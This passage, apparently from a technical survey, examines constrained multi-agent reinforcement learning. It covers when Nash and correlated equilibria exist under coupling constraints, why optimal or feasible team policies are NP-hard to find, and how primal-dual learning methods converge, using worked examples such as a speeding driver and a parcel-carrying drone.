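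- the joint policies form a closed, bounded and convex set;
- the best replies to any policy form a nonempty convex set;
- if a sequence of policies converges and their best replies converge too, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the policies.

The economist Gérard Debreu calls this 1941 theorem the most powerful tool for existence proofs in economics, and Debreu (1975) credits Nash with first applying it to a problem of social equilibrium.

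In a constrained game, the set of policies available to a player depends on what the others do. In the game of Alatur and colleagues, two agents choose action 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and must keep $pq$ at or below 1/2. Agent 1 can choose any $p$ as long as $q$ is at most 1/2. At $q = 0.8$, $p$ can be at most 0.625, and at $q = 1$, at most 1/2. The set shrinks continuously as $q$ rises, so its dependence on $q$ does not break Nash's argument.

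An abrupt change can break the argument. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, give the example of two players who choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 subject to

$$(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)\ge 0,$$

so that neither number may lie above 1/2 while the other lies below it. If $x_2$ is slightly above 1/2, player 1 has to stay between 1/2 and 1. If $x_2$ is exactly 1/2, player 1 can choose anything. A player 1 who prefers small numbers therefore replies with 1/2 as long as $x_2$ is above 1/2, and with 0 once $x_2$ reaches 1/2. The replies converge to 1/2, which is not a best reply to the limit, so Kakutani's third condition fails.

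An equilibrium can exist even when a proof of existence fails. Here the feasible region is two squares that touch at a corner. Restricting play to either square gives an ordinary game with an equilibrium. If the payoffs are concave in each player's own number, at least one of these two equilibria is also an equilibrium of the whole game.

In other games a jump does leave the players without an equilibrium. Suppose a driver speeds with probability $p$ and earns 1 for speeding, while an inspector checks the driver with probability $q$. The inspector gains 1/2 from checking a speeding driver and loses 1/2 from checking a law-abiding one. The driver must keep the probability $pq$ of getting caught at or below a limit $d$, and the inspector has no constraint.

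Let the limit be 0. If the inspector never checks, the driver always speeds, and the inspector would do better to check. But any positive probability of a check forces the driver never to speed, and then the inspector would do better not to check. So no pair of probabilities is an equilibrium, although the driver always has a feasible response.

With a limit of 0.1, there is an equilibrium at $p = 1/2$ and $q = 0.2$. The inspector is indifferent between checking and not checking, and the driver would exceed the limit by speeding more often. For a smaller positive limit $d$, the equilibrium is $p = 1/2$ and $q = 2d$. As $d$ shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches $p = 1/2$ and $q = 0$, but at that point nothing stops the driver from speeding all the time.

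### A margin whatever the others do

Debreu's theorem of 1952 covers games whose players restrict one another's choices. Kenneth Arrow and Debreu later used it to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that each player has a feasible response to anything the others do, and that each player's best attainable payoff varies continuously with the others' choices. In the speeding game with a limit of 0, the driver's best payoff falls from 1 to 0 as soon as $q$ becomes positive, which violates the second assumption.

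The strong Slater condition secures both assumptions in a finite Markov game. It requires that for every agent $i$ and every combination $\pi_{-i}$ of the others' stationary policies, agent $i$ has a policy $\pi_i'$ with

$$J_{c_i}(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) < d_i$$

for all of its constraints at once. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, call this the usual form of the condition for constrained games. They also point out that the condition becomes no easier to satisfy if $\pi_i'$ may depend on the whole history.

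The margin prevents jumps because an agent can mix two responses. Suppose agent $i$ has a feasible response, and a small change in the others' policies pushes its cost above the limit by $\Delta$. Suppose also that agent $i$ has a cautious response whose cost against the new policies is below the limit by a margin $\xi$. If the agent mixes the occupancy measures of the two responses, with weight $\Delta/(\Delta+\xi)$ on the cautious one, the cost is back within the limit. This weight is small when $\Delta$ is small, so every response that was feasible before the change has a feasible response close to it afterwards. In the speeding game, the driver's cautious response is never to speed, which leaves a margin of $d$. If $d = 0$, there is no margin and the game has no equilibrium.

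Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz proved in 2000 that a finite constrained Markov game has an equilibrium in stationary policies under the strong Slater condition. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau summarise the method. If the other agents' stationary policies are fixed, agent $i$ faces a constrained Markov decision process, and a linear programme in its own occupancy measure finds its best responses. The solutions of a linear programme form a convex set, as Kakutani's theorem requires. A fixed point is a list of measures, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the policies that belong to the others. (The division that turns a measure into a policy leaves the action probabilities open in states the agent never visits. One way to deal with this is to give every state a small starting probability, find an equilibrium, and let the extra probability shrink to zero.)

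This proof doesn't need strong duality for the team. In the game of Alatur and colleagues, either agent can always choose action 1, which has no cost and leaves a margin of 1/2, so the theorem applies even though the game has a duality gap. Each agent takes the other's policy as given and solves a single-agent problem, which never has a duality gap in a finite model. In that problem, every history-dependent policy has the same reward and costs as some stationary policy, so no agent can gain from a deviation that depends on the history.

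For long-run averages, the theorem needs an additional assumption, which Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, state as irreducibility. This means roughly that the agents can get from any state to any other under any stationary policies. Altman et al. (2008) recall that without such structure, equilibrium strategies in stochastic games may have to depend on the whole history. Singh and Hemachandra also describe games in which each agent controls its own Markov chain and only the costs connect the agents. Stationary equilibria exist in these games under the same two conditions. Researchers have used such games to model wireless networks.

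Singh and Hemachandra go beyond proving existence and characterise the stationary equilibria of two classes of games. In the first, each agent has its own Markov chain. In the second, one of two players controls all the transitions, and the other player's constraints depend only on the probabilities with which that player plans to choose each action in each state. For both classes, they combine all the agents' linear programmes and their duals into a single optimisation problem whose objective is never negative, and show that its global minima correspond exactly to the stationary equilibria. This problem is in general not convex, so a solver that stops at a local minimum may not have found an equilibrium.

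### Larger state spaces

Later theorems allow countably many states and a continuous range of actions, provided that the game is nearly finite at each transition. General state spaces, such as the positions of a vehicle, cause more difficulty. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove existence for them in 2021 under the strong Slater condition, some continuity assumptions and an additive structure. The rewards and costs have to be sums of one term per agent,

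$$c_i(s,a_1,a_2) = c_i^1(s,a_1) + c_i^2(s,a_2),$$

and the transition probabilities have to split in the same way. This lets them recover an agent's policy from that agent's own occupancy measure and calculate the rewards and costs from the separate measures.

The additive structure excludes the standard example of a shared constraint, in which two cars at a crossing incur a collision cost of 1 if both go and 0 otherwise. If this cost were a sum of two terms, each depending on only one car's action, the costs of "both go" and "both wait" would have the same total as the costs of "only A goes" and "only B goes", but the totals are 1 and 0.

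*Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2023) replaces the additive structure with conditions that make the rewards, costs and transitions depend continuously on the agents' policies. It also allows undiscounted totals if the expected time to reach an end state has a common bound for all policies. Some condition beyond the Slater margin is necessary here, because Levy and McLennan constructed a discounted game with a general state space that has no stationary equilibrium even without constraints. Other work on general state spaces obtains only approximate equilibria.

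### Constraints that bind everyone

The strong Slater condition often fails when agents share a budget. It fails in the introduction's example, which limits the sum of two agents' risks to 0.3, yet that game has many equilibria. Jordan and Kamgarpour criticise Debreu's assumption on the same grounds, namely that some players' violations may leave the others with no feasible strategy.

One cannot simply drop the assumption when each player has a separate constraint. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove this with two players who choose numbers between 0 and 1 and both want their own number to be as small as possible. Player 1's constraint is $x_2 \ge 1/2$, and player 2's is $x_1 \ge 1/2$. Each constraint depends only on the opponent's number. At any feasible pair, player 1 can therefore reduce $x_1$ to 0 without breaking its own constraint, and player 2 can do the same, so there is no equilibrium. (Jordan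 and Kamgarpour print the feasible responses as the numbers from 1/2 to 1. By their own definition a player can choose any number if the opponent's is at least 1/2, and has no feasible response otherwise. The conclusion is unaffected.)

If both constraints apply to both players, the game has an equilibrium at $x_1 = x_2 = 1/2$. Neither player may then make a change that violates the opponent's constraint. This strong assumption about behaviour is natural for a team or for agents that one company controls, but less so for competitors, who may care only about their own limits.

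J. B. Rosen's theorem of 1965 covers shared constraints when the set $C$ of feasible joint strategies is convex and each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy. Convexity lets one avoid the moving sets. For a feasible joint strategy $x$, choose $y$ from the whole of $C$ to maximise

$$\sum_i u_i(y_i, x_{-i}),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $x_{-i}$ stands for the other players' strategies in $x$. The set $C$ stays the same for every $x$, so Kakutani's theorem gives a point $x^*$ that solves its own maximisation problem. If a player could gain by a feasible change of its own strategy, that change would also increase the sum, so $x^*$ is an equilibrium. The shared budget satisfies the theorem because $p_1 + p_2 \le 0.3$ describes a convex set.

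Constraints on products of probabilities usually don't give a convex feasible set. In the game of Alatur and colleagues, the pairs $(p, q) = (1, 1/2)$ and $(1/2, 1)$ are both feasible, but the pair halfway between them, $(3/4, 3/4)$, has $pq = 9/16$, which is above the limit. Every constraint on an event that requires two agents' actions together, such as a collision, contains products of this kind.

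### A theorem for non-convex sets, and its limits

Jordan and Kamgarpour therefore assume less than Rosen. They write constraints as safety scores $c_j(x)$ that must stay at or above a floor, and require each score to be concave in each player's own strategy when the others' strategies are fixed. Expected costs in a one-shot game satisfy this because they are linear in each player's own probabilities. They also assume that at any boundary point of the feasible set where some scores are exactly at their floors, each player must be able to increase all of those scores at once with a small change to its own strategy. The two touching squares violate this assumption at their common corner, where neither player's small changes affect the score.

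They prove that under these assumptions an equilibrium exists whenever the feasible set is not empty. To show that the theorem covers new cases, they give an example in which the product $(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$ must lie between 1/111 and 1/11. Neither Rosen's theorem nor Debreu's applies to it, because the feasible set consists of two separate curved pieces, so it isn't convex, and a player whose opponent chooses 1/2 has no feasible response.

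The proof replaces convexity with contractibility. A set is contractible if one can shrink it continuously to a single point without leaving the set. By a 1950 theorem of E. G. Begle, a continuous map from a closed, bounded, contractible set to itself has a fixed point if the set is also locally contractible, meaning that one can shrink a small enough neighbourhood of any point to that point while staying in the set and close to the point. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume without proof that sets in ordinary space have this second property. Some of these sets lack it, but a region between two continuous curves has it, which covers the case of two players who each choose one number. In that case it is enough to contract one connected piece of the feasible set.

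For two players who choose one number each, the contraction has two stages. The first stage holds $x_1$ fixed and slides $x_2$ to the middle of its feasible interval. Concavity ensures that the feasible responses form an interval, and the boundary assumption ensures that its middle doesn't jump as $x_1$ changes. Every point then lies on a curve with one value of $x_2$ for each $x_1$. The second stage slides $x_1$ towards the middle of its range, with $x_2$ following the curve, until all points meet.

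The map on this piece must send feasible points to feasible points, but simultaneous best replies may not. In Alatur and colleagues' game at $p = q = 0.6$, each agent's best reply is to raise its probability to 0.833, the most that the other's 0.6 allows. If both do this, $pq$ becomes 0.694, which is infeasible. Jordan and Kamgarpour instead let the players reply in turn, each to the latest strategies of the others, so the point remains feasible after every reply. If a full round leaves the point unchanged, no player has changed its strategy, so the point is an equilibrium. A small quadratic penalty on each strategy makes every best reply unique, and the proof ends by letting the penalty go to zero.

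As stated, however, the theorem is false when strategies have two or more dimensions. Suppose two players each choose a point in the unit disc, written as vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the centre, under the shared constraint $x_1\cdot x_2 \geq 1/2$. Player 1's payoff is the inner product of $x_1$ with $x_2$ turned anticlockwise by 30 degrees, and player 2's payoff is the same with the roles exchanged. Both assumptions hold, because the payoffs and the constraint are linear in each player's own vector, and either player can increase $x_1\cdot x_2$ by moving in the direction of the other's vector.

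Every best reply in this game lies on the edge of the disc, so at an equilibrium both vectors would have length 1. The best reply to a vector of length 1 is the vector 30 degrees ahead of it, which the constraint permits because their inner product is 0.87. Each player's vector would therefore have to be 30 degrees ahead of the other's, which is impossible, so the game has no equilibrium.

The contraction fails in its second stage, which moves $x_1$ towards the centre. If $x_1$ is less than 1/2 from the centre, no $x_2$ in the disc satisfies the constraint. The feasible values of $x_1$ therefore form a ring, and the move would take $x_1$ through the hole. A rotation of a ring is a continuous map without a fixed point, and the best replies here behave like such a rotation.

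The argument works for two players who each choose one number, which includes one-shot games with two agents and two actions, such as the one in Alatur and colleagues' work. It doesn't settle the question for larger games. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave Markov games to future work because rewards and costs in those games may not be concave in an agent's own policy.

### Equilibria below the global optimum

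Potential games with shared constraints have a simpler existence proof, which needs neither a Slater margin nor convexity. In a finite Markov game, if any stationary product policies are feasible, the potential has a maximum over them for the same reason as a team's reward does. No agent can gain by a permitted change at that maximum, because the change would lead to another feasible policy with a higher potential. Alatur and colleagues use this reasoning to show that a feasible maximiser of the potential is an equilibrium.

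The converse is false, and their own game shows how far apart the two can be. The common reward is $3 - p - q + 3pq$. If agent 1 increases $p$ slightly, the reward changes at the rate $3q - 1$. Agent 1 therefore wants $p = 0$ when $q$ is below 1/3, is indifferent at $q = 1/3$, and wants the highest feasible $p$ when $q$ is above 1/3. The same holds for agent 2 with the letters exchanged. This gives all the equilibria of the game:

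| Equilibrium | Reward |
|---|---|
| $p = q = 0$ | 3 |
| $p = q = 1/3$ | about 2.67 |
| $pq = 1/2$, with $p$ anywhere from 1/2 to 1 | from 3 at the ends to about 3.09 at $p = q \approx 0.71$ |

Alatur and colleagues identify $p = q = 0$ as an equilibrium in their list of solutions to the dual problem. Only one point on the curve is the global optimum. Reaching it from any other point on the curve would require one agent to take less risk so that the other could take more, but neither can make its change alone without lowering the reward or breaking the limit.

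The equilibrium at $p = q = 1/3$ isn't even a local maximum. If both agents change their probabilities by the same small amount $t$, in either direction, the reward rises by $3t^2$. Neither agent can raise the reward alone, because its own change has no effect while the other stays at 1/3. A proof that an algorithm finds an equilibrium therefore doesn't rule out that it stops here, at a lower reward than the agents would get from always choosing action 1.

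No general theorem can guarantee that an equilibrium earns some fixed fraction of the optimum. In the shared-budget example, suppose a risky action by agent 2 earns 100 instead of 2. The team's optimum is then 30, but the equilibrium in which agent 1 uses the whole budget still earns only 0.3. The constraint creates this bad equilibrium, because without a limit each agent would always take the risk whatever the other did, and the only equilibrium would be the global optimum.

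A team can also get stuck below the global optimum when the feasible set is in separate pieces. In Jordan and Kamgarpour's example with two curved pieces, suppose both players receive the reward $x_1 + x_2$. In the piece where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both below 1/2, no equilibrium has a reward above about 0.81. The global optimum is in the other piece and has a reward of about 1.68. To reach that piece, both players have to cross 1/2 together, because a player who crosses alone violates the constraint.

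### What a shared signal adds

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and tells each agent only its own action, and no agent can gain by departing from this advice. A modification is a rule for departing from it. Ziyi Chen, Shaocong Ma and Yi Zhou extended the idea to constrained Markov games in 2022. In a constrained correlated equilibrium, the advised policy is feasible and no modification increases an agent's reward while satisfying that agent's constraints.

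Without constraints it is enough to check deterministic modifications, such as "whenever the advice is action 1, take action 2". With constraints, checking only these gives a weaker notion of equilibrium, as *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) reports from earlier work. In the risky/safe example with one agent and a limit of 0.3, suppose the advice is always to play safe. The only deterministic modification is always to take the risk, which is infeasible, so the advice passes this check. But an agent that departs from the advice 30 per cent of the time stays within the limit and earns 0.3 instead of 0. The definition therefore has to allow randomised modifications to exclude such cases.

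Every constrained Nash equilibrium is also a constrained correlated equilibrium. Under a product policy, an agent learns nothing from its advice about what the others will do in the current state, so it can achieve no more by modifying the advice than by changing its own policy. Constrained correlated equilibria therefore also exist under the strong Slater condition. Without that condition, there may be no equilibrium even with a signal. In the speeding game with a limit of 0, the mediator can never advise the driver to speed and the inspector to check at the same time. An inspector advised to check would then know that the driver isn't speeding, and would ignore the advice. If the mediator never advises a check, the driver always speeds, and the inspector would do better to check. So this game has no constrained correlated equilibrium either.

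A mediator's signal makes a team's best joint policy stable. In Alatur and colleagues' game, the mediator can base its advice on the shared coin toss that earns the team 3.5. An agent who disobeys only causes a mismatch, which earns 2 instead of 3 or 4. More generally, any permitted modification of a team's best feasible joint policy produces another feasible joint policy, which can't earn more. The best joint policy is therefore a constrained correlated equilibrium, and it exists whenever some joint policy is feasible.

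The poor equilibria remain, since $p = q = 1/3$ is also a correlated equilibrium. But a designer who knows a finite model and can provide the signal can avoid them by solving the linear programme that treats the team as one agent. This gives the best joint policy, and no agent has a reason to deviate from it.

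## Complexity results on finding feasible and optimal policies

A best feasible policy may exist but take too long to find. Complexity theory measures how the number of computing steps grows with the length of a problem's description, and it counts an algorithm as fast if this growth is polynomial, meaning bounded by a fixed power of that length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, which most researchers believe is impossible. If they are right, no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. NP-hardness is a worst-case property, so it doesn't determine how long a typical instance takes or how hard it is to get close to the optimum.

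For one agent with a known finite model, the linear programme can be solved in polynomial time, however many cost limits there are. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) adds that this holds only if the programme can be written in polynomial space. A programme that treats a team as one agent needs a variable for every joint action in every state. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, and twenty have about 95 trillion. If each agent also has its own state, such as a position, the number of joint states grows exponentially too, as *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) points out. Teams without constraints also have this problem, but constraints add a separate difficulty that can arise even with one or two agents.

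### All-or-nothing choices

Suppose a drone passes three parcels, one after another, and can take or leave each. They weigh 5, 4 and 3 kilograms and earn 10, 7 and 5, and the drone can carry 7 kilograms. Its best load is the second and third parcels, which earn 12, although the first parcel earns the most per kilogram.

If the limit applies only to the expected load and the drone may randomise, it does better by always taking the first parcel and taking the second with probability 1/2. The expected load is then 7 and the expected reward 13.5. The drone can find this policy with a simple rule, which is to take parcels in order of reward per kilogram and randomise over the one that no longer fits. A deterministic drone can't use this rule and has to compare whole combinations of parcels, whose number doubles with each additional parcel.

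The knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, is NP-hard. Every instance can be written as a constrained Markov decision process with one state, where rewards and costs depend on the step, so finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard too. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, credits Eugene Feinberg (2000) with the original hardness proof for limits on an expected total. Allowing randomised policies doesn't always remove this hardness, because in some problems deterministic policies are already optimal. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) describes one such problem, with limited resources, and proves that it is NP-complete.

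The hard knapsack instances have weights with many digits. With whole-number weights and a limit of 7, the drone's load can take only eight values, from 0 to 7, so the problem can be solved with a small table of the best reward for each load at each step. With 30-digit weights, the table would be far too large to store.

McMahan uses a similar table to approximate the best deterministic policy under one limit. For each target reward, the algorithm looks for the cheapest policy that reaches it, and it rounds the rewards so that there are few targets to consider. The costs stay exact, so the policy respects the limit, while its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With $H$ steps, $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards of size at most $r_{\max}$, the running time is at most of the order of

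$$\frac{H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

This bound is polynomial as long as the rewards are not too large. But for ten steps, ten states, two actions, rewards up to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is already about $2\times10^{15}$ operations, ignoring constants.

### Budgets that hold in every run

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study budgets that the accumulated cost may never exceed in any run. Randomising then doesn't help the drone, because wherever a policy randomises, the agent can instead take the best of the actions the policy might have chosen. Every run still stays within the budget, and the expected reward is no lower. The best reward is therefore 12 again. They prove that the problem is NP-complete even with one state and two actions. If the costs have few digits, an agent can solve it quickly by treating its accumulated cost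 as part of the state.

With two budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. Suppose the drone must take all three parcels and put each into one of two bags that hold 6 kilograms each. The parcels weigh 12 kilograms in total, so each bag must hold exactly 6, but no split achieves this. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard in general. If the limits apply only to expected loads and the drone may randomise, it can meet them by tossing a fair coin for each parcel, which gives each bag an expected load of 6 kilograms.

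Allowing small violations can make such problems tractable. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives an algorithm whose policy earns at least as much as the best feasible one and exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$. In the example, a tolerance of 1 kilogram allows a split into 5 and 7. The algorithm also handles limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, for which no polynomial-time approximation was previously known. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of limits, so it is polynomial only when that number is fixed.

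Restricting an agent to simple policies can also make a problem harder. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history the agent can reach. In the paper's example, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where a risky action has reward 1 and cost 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other two states. A stationary policy can never take the risky action, because the agent may have come from state 1, so its reward is 0. An agent that remembers where it started can take the risky action after state 2, which gives an expected reward of $\gamma/2$.

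Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with memory if small constraint violations are allowed. A list of actions for every history would be exponentially long, so their agent tracks only two numbers, the reward and the cost that it still has to accumulate. At each step, it picks its action probabilities and a new pair of numbers for each possible next state.

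*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard when constraints must hold in the worst of several possible models. The problem remains NP-hard even if the worst case is chosen separately for each state and action, which usually makes robust problems easier. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the result holds for every permitted error below about 0.37.

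### Independent agents who must agree

Citing a 1986 result by Hans Witsenhausen, Jordan and Kamgarpour report that finding a feasible joint strategy is NP-hard when the players share constraints that are convex only in each player's own strategy. The parcels example shows how such constraints can make a problem hard.

Suppose one of the three parcels appears at random in front of two agents, who each privately name bag 1 or bag 2, after which the process ends. A disagreement costs 1, and the limit on this cost is 0. If the agents name bag 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, they disagree with probability

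$$p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

This is linear in $p$ for a fixed $q$, and in $q$ for a fixed $p$. It is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are both 0 or both 1, so the constraint forces independent agents to be deterministic. If the expected load of each bag is also limited to 2 kilograms, half of the parcels' average weight, a joint policy is feasible only if it splits the weight of the three parcels equally between the bags. Finding a feasible policy is therefore as hard as the puzzle with the two bags. With a shared coin, the agents could always name the same bag, choosing each bag half of the time.

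Requiring the agents to act independently adds quadratic equations to the linear programme. Chen and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Murty and Kabadi for the view that such problems are "probably" NP-complete. This is not a proof, and neither is the lack of a known fast algorithm, since one may still exist. The equations for product policies could also be an easy special case. There seems to be no published proof for exactly their model, but the parcel example provides one, since it is a constrained team problem with three constraints. Finding the best policy is hard even with two constraints. If the agents decide whether to take each parcel, must never disagree, and have a limit on their expected load, they face the knapsack problem.

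The problem remains hard when the Slater condition holds. A limit of exactly 0 on disagreements violates this condition, but with a positive limit, always leaving the parcel satisfies both constraints strictly. If the limit is small enough, both agents must still be so close to deterministic that rounding their probabilities gives a solution to the original knapsack problem.

The hardness also doesn't depend on long numbers if the number of constraints can grow. Suppose we replace the parcels with $n$ yes-or-no questions and add a constraint for each condition of the form "the answer to question 1 is yes, or to question 2 no, or to question 3 yes". Finding answers that meet all the conditions is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. Allowing violations smaller than $1/(2n)$ doesn't make the problem easier, because rounding the agents' probabilities still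 gives correct answers. So if an algorithm could find a joint policy with violations of at most $\varepsilon$ for every feasible team problem, in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the problem, it would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Convergence theorems with such rates for all constrained teams are therefore very unlikely, although many exist for a single agent.

### Equilibria

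When the agents have separate rewards, a theorem often guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but finding one can still be hard. The class PPAD contains search problems in which following a path step by step always leads to a solution, but the path may be exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of these. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite proofs that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-hard. Those games have no constraints, but adding limits too loose to matter turns any of them into a constrained game, so the constrained problem is at least as hard.

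Finding a good equilibrium can be harder still. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties, even in symmetric two-player games. One such property, listed in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, is that the players' total reward exceeds a given threshold. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total reward is therefore NP-hard even without constraints.

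Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are easier without constraints, and linear programming solves the one-shot version. When each player has a separate constraint that depends on the opponent's strategy, such games are computationally intractable even if the payoff is concave in one player's strategy and convex in the other's (Daskalakis and co-authors, 2021; Bernasconi and co-authors, 2024; both cited by Jordan and Kamgarpour). According to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), the problem remains hard even if all the constraints are linear. If the players instead share their constraints and the feasible joint strategies form a convex set, established methods can solve the game.

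*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) proves that when budgets must hold in every run, deciding whether any feasible joint policy exists is NP-hard, even for two-player zero-sum games with one state and two joint actions. With only two joint actions, one player has no choice, so the difficulty comes from having two budgets to satisfy rather than from conflict between the players.

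### Private observations

Agents who see different parts of a hidden state face a much harder problem, even as a team without constraints. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists a result of Bernstein and co-authors (2002) that planning for two or more such agents over a finite number of steps is NEXP-hard, and NEXP-complete if there are fewer steps than states. NEXP is like NP, except that solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas NP-hardness rules one out only if P ≠ NP, which is unproved.

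Part of the reason is that a policy can be very long. With two possible observations at each step, an agent can have more than two million different histories within 20 steps, and its policy may need a separate action for each. A single agent can summarise its history by the probability of each hidden state, but a team member also has to consider what the others may have seen and how they will respond to it.

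### Easier cases and a safe start

Many problems are much easier than the worst case. McMahan suggests studying average instances of the deterministic problem, for which exact methods already exist, though they can be slow. Special structure can also help, and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* mentions an algorithm that guarantees at least half of the best reward for a class of team problems in which the agents' movements don't affect one another.

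Agents that see the state and plan together can easily find a feasible policy when they share a single constraint. As with a single agent, they only need to minimize the constrained cost, and some deterministic joint policy does so. Alatur and colleagues describe another easy case, with several constraints, in which each agent has its own transitions and the constraints separate by agent. Each agent can then minimize its own costs without considering the others.

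Agents who learn separately may fail to find a feasible policy even with one constraint. Suppose two agents share a cost that is 0 if both choose action 1, 1 if both choose action 2, and 2 if they differ, and that must not exceed 0.5. If both start with action 2, either agent raises the cost by changing alone, so neither has a reason to move towards a feasible policy. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* avoids this problem by assuming that the agents start from a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit.

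Jordan and Kamgarpour also start from a known feasible strategy, because finding one is NP-hard in general. This assumption is often reasonable in practice, since a fleet of vehicles can usually begin by standing still. But knowing a feasible strategy does not make the global optimum easy to find. The two agents who decide whether to take each parcel can always satisfy the constraints by leaving them all, yet finding their best policy is still NP-hard.

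## Convergence theorems for several learners

Finding an optimal policy for a constrained team is NP-hard even when the search starts from a feasible policy, so no efficient algorithm can find one in every game unless P = NP. Most convergence proofs for several learners therefore guarantee only a stationary point, an approximate Nash equilibrium, or a policy whose error depends on the structure of the game.

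### Gradient methods that stop at stationary points

*Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a team without a central controller. Every agent sees the state and all the actions, but knows only its own reward, costs and limits. The team aims to maximise average reward while staying within every agent's limits. Agents can exchange messages only with their neighbours in a communication network.

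Each agent keeps its own copy of the whole team's policy and multipliers for its own constraints. In every round it averages its copy with those of its neighbours, takes a gradient step on the Lagrangian, and adjusts its multipliers according to how much its constraints are violated. Because an agent can compute only its own part of the gradient, it also keeps a running estimate of the team's average gradient.

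The method takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations to come within $\varepsilon$ of a stationary point. Lu, Zhang and colleagues also describe this result as an optimality gap that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ over $N$ iterations. But Chen and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that a gradient vanishes. It doesn't bound the shortfall in reward or the constraint violation.

The game that Alatur and colleagues used to prove a duality gap illustrates the difference. Two agents choose action 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their common reward is $3-p-q+3pq$, and the cost $pq$ must not exceed 1/2. At the global optimum, $p$ and $q$ are both about 0.71 and the team earns 3.09. Suppose both agents start by always choosing action 2, the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0, and all three numbers move by ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1. The slope of the Lagrangian for agent 1 is

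$$3q - 1 - \lambda q,$$

which is $2-\lambda$ when $q = 1$. So the agents don't move until $\lambda$ has passed 2, which takes 40 rounds at a cost of twice the limit. Then both probabilities fall, pass 0.71, and reach 0 some 20 rounds later. At that point each agent's slope is $-1$ whatever the multiplier, so the agents keep choosing action 1 and earn 3, even after $\lambda$ has fallen back to 0.

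The global optimum is also a stationary point, with $\lambda$ at about 1.59, but this method can't converge to it. If both agents change their probabilities by the same small amount $t$ at that multiplier, the Lagrangian rises by about $1.4\,t^2$, so each gradient step moves them further from the optimum. This happens because the duality gap means that no multiplier makes the optimum a maximiser of the Lagrangian.

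A stationary point can also be infeasible, as in the previous section's example of two agents with a shared cost. When both choose action 2, the cost is twice the limit, but any small change to their policies would raise it further, so a higher multiplier gives them more reason to stay. If their reward is constant and the multiplier is capped, the algorithm stops at this policy with the multiplier at its cap.

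Chen and colleagues list two more primal-dual results for teams, both from 2023. One, again, proves only that a gradient vanishes. The other splits each policy into a base policy and a perturbation, and proves that the perturbation converges while the base policy stays fixed.

### Solving the team's problem in every round

Chen and colleagues analyse a stronger primal-dual method. In each round the agents find a nearly optimal policy for the current multipliers. Finding this policy is a team problem without constraints, which always has a deterministic solution. The agents then adjust the multipliers, and after $T$ rounds the algorithm outputs the policy from a randomly chosen round.

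The constraints take the form of safety scores $V_k$ that must reach floors $b_k$. The theorem bounds the shortfall in reward, relative to the global optimum, by a term of order $1/\sqrt T$. For the violations it gives

$$\sum_k \Lambda_k\,\mathbb E\bigl[(b_k - V_k)_+\bigr] \;\le\; \frac{C}{\sqrt T} + 2\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the duality gap, $C$ doesn't depend on $T$, and the subscript $+$ means that negative numbers count as zero. The weight $\Lambda_k$ is the cap on the $k$-th multiplier. If some policy exceeds the floor by $\xi_k$, the cap is

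$$\Lambda_k = \frac{1}{\xi_k}\Bigl(\frac{2}{1-\gamma} + 2\Delta\Bigr).$$

The agents therefore need to know a margin and the duality gap before they start. They can use the upper bound $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of the exact gap.

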